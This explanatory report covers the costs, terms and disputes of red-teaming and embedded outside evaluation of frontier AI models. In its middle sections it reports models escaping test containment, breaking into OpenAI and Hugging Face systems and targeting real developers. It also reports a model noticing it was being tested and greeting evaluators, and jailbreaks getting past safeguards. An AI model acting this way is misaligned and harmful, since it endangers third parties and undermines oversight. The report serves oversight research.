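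Government institutes also test some models. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and has described joint red-teaming of its biological safeguards with them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes AISI's tests of whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off the filters that ordinary users face. AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model must break into, can no longer be used to tell the best models apart. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests there.

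*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, gives the most precisely dated example of a fix and retest, for that same OpenAI model. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters off, the model had refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, though earlier pre-release versions had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one with its filters off refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received access.

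Anthropic also made at least one late repair. Its reviewers noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as an effective way of coping, so staff changed the chat product's standing instructions before launch, which they call a partial fix.

Outside testers advise on the release, but the company decides. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as falling between its two biological thresholds and placed it in the lower of two cyber tiers, while noting that it was getting closer to the upper one. It then released Fable to the public with extra blocks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a harder case. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, delayed parts of the release, and then concluded that new safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

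### Pricing the work

Neither Anthropic's system card nor SecureBio's summary gives a fee, but published rates for similar work allow rough estimates. METR paid experienced programmers $150 an hour in a 2025 study of AI coding tools. At that rate, Trajectory Labs' 74 hours would cost $11,100, and the five biologists' 16 hours each would cost $12,000 in total. A contractor's invoice would also cover preparation, overheads and profit, and people who understand both pathogens and weapons programmes can probably charge more. Even at triple the rate, the two exercises together would cost less than $70,000.

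Developers also pay bounties for successful attacks. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, and OpenAI offered the same sum for one that defeated GPT-5's biological safeguards. Such bounties buy a lot of labour cheaply. In February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking a new Anthropic filter in a public contest. The company paid a total of $55,000, or about $15 an hour, and most contestants earned nothing. But a company can't tell bounty hunters what to test, and someone who finds a good jailbreak may prefer to publish it or keep it.

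Computing costs depend on how long each test runs. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025), Princeton-led researchers ran 21,730 attempts by AI agents across nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 an attempt. Tests of advanced hacking skill can cost far more per attempt. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 410 times on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and each run could last up to 300 turns. The model rereads much of the conversation at every turn, so it processes far more text than it writes. If each run used five million tokens of input and half a million of output, it would cost $60 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. All 410 runs would cost $24,600. Anthropic pays less than list price to use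 its own model, though it could have sold that capacity to customers.

Tests also become less useful over time, and somebody has to build new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. The company's staff therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026.

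Evaluators also run human comparison studies, because a model's score is hard to interpret without them. For a test of biological sequence design, Anthropic was able to compare its model with 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had recruited from the top of the American job market. METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks, uses 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts for comparison. At $150 an hour, those attempts would cost $85,200.

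The table puts these pieces together for an imaginary model. The quantities for test construction and management are invented, as are the token counts.

| Component | Quantity | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist time | 154 hours | $150 an hour | $23,100 |
| Computing | 410 long agent runs | $60 a run | $24,600 |
| Test construction | 20 tasks at 120 hours each | $150 an hour | $360,000 |
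| Human comparison | 71 attempts of 8 hours | $150 an hour | $85,200 |
| Management | 10 employees for 3 months | $100,000 each | $1,000,000 |

The total is about $1.5 million, and two-thirds of it pays for the company's own staff, who recruit testers, negotiate contracts, keep unreleased models secure and argue over results. When Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in Fable's safeguards, Anthropic's reviewers had to read the transcripts and decide whether each one broke its rules. A real programme covers many more risks than this estimate does, so the total could easily be several times higher. The proportions are more informative than the total, because the hours that outsiders can count in a system card are probably a small part of the cost.

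Calculating the cost of red-teaming a model would require knowing the number of employees who work on testing, the computing they use, contractors' fees, and the share of the cost of building each test attributable to that model. Testing by government institutes leaves another gap, because taxpayers fund the institutes and their staff costs don't appear in a developer's accounts.

### Cheaper attacks and dearer tests

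Automation has made it much cheaper to repeat an attack. Trajectory Labs sent about 88 requests an hour, which is fast for a team that also has to think about the replies. An automated attacker can run all night against every new snapshot. Gray Swan, another contractor, trained one on strategies from its public red-teaming contests. It tried to extract information from Fable 5.1 on 200 sensitive questions and got something useful on two. Models also grade most of the answers, which used to take people many hours of reading.

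People are still needed where the right answer is unknown or where checking it takes experience. Anthropic's biology reviewers found that some of the model's confident figures were guesses, and that users without the expertise to challenge them tended to carry the errors forward. Anthropic plans to drop one automatically graded biology test because its scoring may reject workable approaches and accept unworkable ones. In cybersecurity, every partial success Trajectory Labs had against Fable required substantial manual effort.

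As models improve, the tests that still challenge them get longer. METR doubted that Mythos 5.1 could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and testing that directly would take weeks. The cost of paying human experts to attempt the same tasks for comparison rises in proportion. Digital Today reported that one of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours by hand. At $150 an hour, ten experts attempting a task of that length would cost $30,000. For a 160-hour task, about a month's work, they would cost $240,000.

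Some developers respond by relying less on formal tests. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Instead, it relied mainly on the judgment of employees who used the model every day and found that it wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers. This kind of assessment costs almost nothing extra and may well be better evidence than the older tests, but nobody outside the company can repeat it.

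Safeguards also increase the amount of testing needed. SecureBio had to test GPT-6.2 Astra with every protection on, with the outer filters off, and with no biological safeguards, because a result for one configuration may not hold for another.

### When tests reached real systems

A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous to test, as three organisations found in 2026. In July, during internal cyber tests, models at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to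 respond sooner. METR also investigated the incident.

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber test runs and found three cases in which models had compromised real organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were doing exercises run with an outside testing company, Irregular, in misconfigured environments that let them reach the internet. Anthropic had used AI agents for the search so that it could disclose quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts. In August its staff found a fourth case, from January, in those transcripts, as Anthropic later explained.

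On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. AISI had run one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The developer it approached refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

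All three organisations then had to pay for better containment and for investigation. AISI is building live monitoring and tighter network controls into its tests, and it has searched about 40,000 old transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour. At 500 tokens a message and $8 per million tokens, a model could read all four million for about $16,000. Forensic specialists and lost research time cost more. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls. OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, including one that it did not restart until 28 August.

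OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. At that rate, if a tenth of it had stood idle for two weeks, the company would have wasted about $19 million, more than ten times the cost of the imaginary test programme above. The figure would be higher now because OpenAI's computing has grown, but lower if the company found other uses for the idle chips, as it may have.

The cost of liability is harder to estimate. Breaking into someone's computer can lead to criminal charges and civil claims, but many of the relevant laws depend on intent, and courts have little experience with break-ins that no person intended. Anthropic already carries some of this risk because it accepts uncapped liability in some of its agreements with outside evaluators. Without such terms, a small evaluator might refuse hazardous work because it could not pay a large claim itself.

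Because of the incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

### What a passed exercise shows

When red-teamers fail to break a model, the result applies only to the attacks they tried, with the time and access they had. Gray Swan's attack program found no working attack on Fable 5.1 in 24 scenarios. By a statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is about 12 per cent. That limit holds only if future attackers behave like Gray Swan's program, but real attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

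Red-teamers sometimes get past a model's safeguards quickly. AISI's testers took about six hours to do so with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and then got dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared, Digital Today reported. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Within a day, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintains that it has found no jailbreak of "critical" severity for Fable 5. Both claims can be true, because a jailbreak counts as critical only if it is powerful, broad, easy to use and easy to find.

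Tests of what a model can do, or is inclined to do, can also mislead. A model may do badly because testers prompted it poorly, or behave well because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra for the second problem. It also built tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. Astra was a large improvement on this failure, which OpenAI already knew about. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra in none.

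The people who run these exercises mostly don't present them as proof of safety. Anthropic wrote that it does not expect its filters to be "perfectly robust" and that it tests them to find and patch jailbreaks. METR stated that its work on Mythos 5.1 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. On this view, a red-team exercise is valuable for the faults it finds. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra supports this view, because it exposed a serious gap that OpenAI then closed before the public could use the model.

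But developers also cite the results when they explain why a model is safe enough to release, and for that purpose undiscovered faults matter more than fixed ones. The updated GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request on the benchmark that had exposed the gap. That doesn't show whether it would refuse the same help if asked in a way SecureBio hadn't thought of, and OpenAI had four days between the final report and the release to test this.

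## How outside evaluators work with AI companies

SecureBio worked on GPT-6.2 Astra for less than three weeks, and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Both tested a nearly finished model, wrote up their findings and left. Companies also ask outsiders to review their written risk assessments, to certify their management processes and, increasingly, to work inside the company for weeks or months. People often call all four arrangements audits, but strictly, an audit is an outside check against a stated standard. METR once published a note clarifying that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything.

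| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | For how long | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | A model close to release, sometimes with its written reasoning | Days or weeks | Evaluator or company; some contracts require the company's approval |
| Review of a risk report | The company's argument and some of the confidential evidence for it | Weeks or months | Evaluator, after the company's redactions |
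| Certification | Policies, records and interviews about how the company manages AI | Some days each year | Company announces the certificate; the detailed findings usually stay private |
| Embedded evaluation | Models in training, internal tools and records, some staff | Six weeks or more | Evaluator, after the company's redactions |

### Short tests

Government institutes ran some of the early tests. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. Each institute separately tested the model's skill in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. They published a joint technical report the following month (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

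Private evaluators sometimes get only a few days to test a model. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. It had three days to run six test environments on a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Its staff could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, on only two of those days.

Apollo also tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which misbehaved much less than its predecessors but wrote far more often that it might be in a test. One of its chains of thought included a greeting to the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo therefore put less trust in the low misbehaviour rate.

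Giving outside evaluators more days with the same model would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal tests, so an outside evaluator who saw only the final version could not have caught it.

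### Reviews of risk reports

In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. A reviewer checks the argument and the evidence. An early example of such a review is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR knew what was being withheld from the public. METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

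Companies sometimes change a report while an outside evaluator is reviewing it. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report. The second accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text, and an appendix explained how the two versions differed.

An outside reviewer can also disagree with a company in public. Anthropic's August report had a section on the risk that AI automates AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended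 on the redacted information.

### Certification

The main management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. To get a certificate, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and keep records of this work. An accredited certifier first reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples the records to see whether people follow the procedures. The certifier normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment after three years. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025.

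Certification is the only one of the four arrangements with a settled standard. The standard covers how a company manages risk, but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A certifier can confirm that a developer assesses the risk of biological weapons every quarter and has a named person in charge, without testing the model's knowledge of biology. Certification may help a business customer compare suppliers, but it gives the public little information about whether a new model is safe to release.

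### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR tried a broader kind of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model or models and read their unedited chains of thought. Each also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers companies rather than a particular model, so METR can repeat the exercise without waiting for a model release.

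METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Some of the evidence came from a separate exercise, started by an Anthropic employee, in which a red team worked inside that company. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

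METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could use, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and their comments led to minor edits, but they had no right to approve the report. METR had less freedom under some of its earlier contracts, which required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

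METR acknowledged the pilot's weak points. Any company could have left silently before approving the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting them, partly to keep its working relationships with the companies. One reader commented under the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left, or which of the four had the weakest controls. A regulator would probably most want to know the second.

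### The September pledges and Anthropic's terms

The Hugging Face incident made companies willing to promise evaluators more access. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedding.

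Anthropic named its first partner on 18 September. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will lead work on red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

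The more closely watched arrangement is with METR. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and had opened early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six METR employees received company equipment and desks. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

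METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what they hid.

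Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. The public cannot examine this evidence, so it has to rely on their uncertain judgement. The assessment still produced far more than a short test would have. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it raised concern in the field about how close companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation of the practice.

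### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations with different tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers.
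- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second project, a test of OpenAI's monitoring, is agreed only in outline.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess the quality of the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

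Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms of such work. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee beforehand. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

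Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The complete report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, called the Safety and Security Committee, which provides independent oversight. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed serious deception in an internal-only model, it would report this to the committee but could not publish it.

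### Apollo's pilot

Apollo's agreement is the best one to follow step by step. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors. They have four questions:

1. Did training reward subversion? To find out, Apollo needs training data and records of how OpenAI stepped in during training, because a model may have earned a high score by hiding something.
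2. Can strong tests and red-teaming provoke subversion? This takes access to models, tools and computing.
3. Has any model attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using the model for their own work? The evidence would be in monitoring records and logs.
4. If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, would anyone be able to detect that reasoning?

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the first question and one on the other three. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the disclosure rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

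A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its findings. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reported. Such an employee could not discuss a problem with Apollo in any detail without the company's knowledge.

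Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". With that scope, Apollo could answer part of the first question and very little of the other three. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and accused Apollo of trying to influence decisions while talks were still under way.

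Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had always described the assessment as having two stages, so Apollo could have received limited access at first, with more to follow. But in its announcement, OpenAI promised a good deal for the first stage alone, including several models, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. Faisal reported that Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, had argued in a memo that Apollo was getting less than OpenAI had announced, and too little to assess the four claims. The talks had not ended by 5 December.

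### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, had objected to the programme before the quarrel with Apollo. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. Employees can normally use Slack and talk to colleagues without prior approval. Von Arx also argued that interviews matter because staff can tell evaluators what they have overlooked.

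OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for checking its safety claims.

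The critics are right about the wording of Altman's pledge. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements and has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, said its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had also said from the start that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

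OpenAI has a better case under the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz thought the programme plausibly meets that commitment, and he welcomed it as a voluntary step. But he worried that OpenAI seemed to be retreating, because it cited the accord and not Altman's stronger promise. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. It will be fair to call the pilot a "first phase" if OpenAI grants that access.

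### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, so a personnel dispute at OpenAI drew a lot of attention. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

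OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not disclose the specifics or link the dismissals to METR or the incident.

The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter. They denied having leaked concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had verbally given the way Korbak communicated with METR as the reason. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak added. In Wang's case, OpenAI's stated reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email. Wang said the company had granted this access for recruiting work and had never acted on a request to remove it.

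Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence, and the two accounts of Korbak's case could both be true. A company can ask an employee to work with an evaluator and also have rules about what that employee may share, which Korbak may or may not have broken. Either way, employees who have seen a colleague lose a job over contact with METR, for reasons the company won't explain, will probably be more careful with the next evaluator.

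The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI signed METR up again six weeks later, so the first fear has not come true. The second is harder to dismiss, given the approved lists and the attestation rule, though OpenAI may have wanted those rules anyway.

### The Forum's five conditions

Evaluators set out what they wanted before most of these agreements existed, in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026). It has more than 100 signatories, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some signatories work at METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which stand to gain from the access demanded in the letter, though they signed in a personal capacity. The agreements' published terms meet some of the letter's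 conditions but not others.

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, have full control over their reports and do no other significant business with it. Transluce comes close, since it keeps editorial control subject to redactions and takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Accenture is a harder case, because it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. Goodfire's role resembles contract research, as Mowshowitz observed.

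2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish disagreements. OpenAI has four and Anthropic is working with three. METR's public doubt about Anthropic's early warning threshold is the sort of disagreement the Forum had in mind.

3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak to the board without a filter. Redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Transluce can go straight to the board committee, and it published its terms in unusual detail. But OpenAI can ask it to remove any "non-public information", which is much broader than the Forum's list, and the ban on results from internal-only models goes further still. Anthropic's reason for its redactions, keeping commercially useful knowledge from competitors, probably fits the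 Forum's exception for intellectual property, even though they removed most of the best evidence.

4. Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or through loss of funding. Transluce's list of terms includes a way to escalate disputes to executives and the board committee, but no promise not to sue. The uncapped liability that Anthropic accepts in some of its evaluator contracts covers claims by third parties, which is a different danger. A company can also simply decline to invite an evaluator back, and METR's account of its own pilot suggests that evaluators feel this pressure without anyone threatening them.

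5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess risk for the company, except to customers' data and other third parties' sensitive data. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to this on paper. None of OpenAI's agreements appears to.

The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators work. It doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use the standard.

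### Evaluating without safety standards

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, values outside checks but argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An evaluator can verify a claim only if it is precise enough to be proved false and there is an agreed way to test it. Cotra thinks both are missing for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies' safety claims are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

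Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger, looking for evidence in many different ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Publication would help other companies copy safety methods that work, because competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could join the argument about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra admits that full openness is impossible, and METR itself did not publish the prompts or code from its Hugging Face investigation.

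Cotra wants the evidence published, partly so that competitors can learn from it. METR's November assessment at Anthropic shows how hard this will be, because Anthropic withheld evidence that could have helped competitors. The two aims are compatible if a company can separate evidence about how it monitors its models from evidence about how it builds them faster. But in an assessment of how much AI speeds up research, the evidence is largely about building models faster.

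Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) nevertheless proposes starting from claims. Developers would state their safety claims and embedded evaluators would try to verify or falsify them, a design borrowed from auditing in other high-stakes industries. The four questions in Apollo's OpenAI pilot come from its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which phrases them as statements a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue. The list partly answers Cotra, because a developer that accepts it has to commit to something an outsider can test.

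The claims are still less exact than they look. One is that "strong" evaluations suggest no tendency towards subversion, but there is no agreed standard for "strong". Another is that no model ever attempted subversion during internal use, which a single clear case would disprove but no search can fully confirm. Suppose a company has 10 million internal transcripts, and Apollo reads a random 100,000 and finds no subversion. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 300 attempts across all the transcripts. Even that limit holds only if Apollo would recognise subversion in a transcript, so the third claim can't be much more certain than the fourth.

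## What outside evaluation costs and who pays for it

The best-known figures for the cost of outside evaluation concern METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. METR reportedly used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid model use) in six days. It reportedly estimates that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million. METR raises money for such work, so its estimate could be too high.

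### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Platformer reported that the days were spread over July and August and that the resulting report was 91 pages long.

The credits come to about $67,000 a day. At $150 an hour, the rate used earlier for specialists, three people working eight hours a day cost $3,600 a day, or $21,600 for the six-day visit. Computing therefore cost more than 18 times as much as the labour on site, though analysis and writing probably took weeks more.

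Most of the credits probably paid for models to read records. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At 500 tokens a message and $8 per million tokens, a model could read all the messages once for $280. The agents' full transcripts are much longer. At the same price, $400,000 buys 50 billion tokens of reading, or about 42 million per agent. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they also couldn't assume the records were genuine.

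Ordinary benchmarks cost far less than the roughly $400,000 METR used on one incident. Stanford researchers released HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, in 2022. Running it through a paid interface then cost between $85 and $10,926 per model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total for 30 models at roughly $100,000, including computing time for the open ones.

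### Why two months would cost over $10 million

At $67,000 a day, two months would cost about $4 million if the computers ran every day, or $2.9 million if they ran only on the roughly 43 working days. METR's estimate is at least two and a half times as high.

The six-day investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and relied largely on records of what the agents had done. To find out why they did it, a longer inquiry would probably have to run similar agents again with one thing changed, such as the instructions or the difficulty of the task, and repeat each version enough times to rule out chance. At the earlier estimate of $60 for each long agent run, one rerun with 1,200 agents would cost $72,000, and 50 reruns would cost $3.6 million.

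The table shows one way to reach $10 million. The breakdown is invented, and METR's own may look quite different.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | $67,000 a day for 60 days | $4.0 million |
| Rerunning the agents | 50 versions at $72,000 | $3.6 million |
| Investigators | 20 people for 43 days at $1,200 a day | $1.0 million |
| Security, tools, lawyers and writing | Remainder | $1.4 million |

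Even with a team almost seven times as large, labour is only a tenth of the total cost. If models become cheaper to run, the cost of such an inquiry could fall quickly, unless the agents being investigated also produce more output to read.

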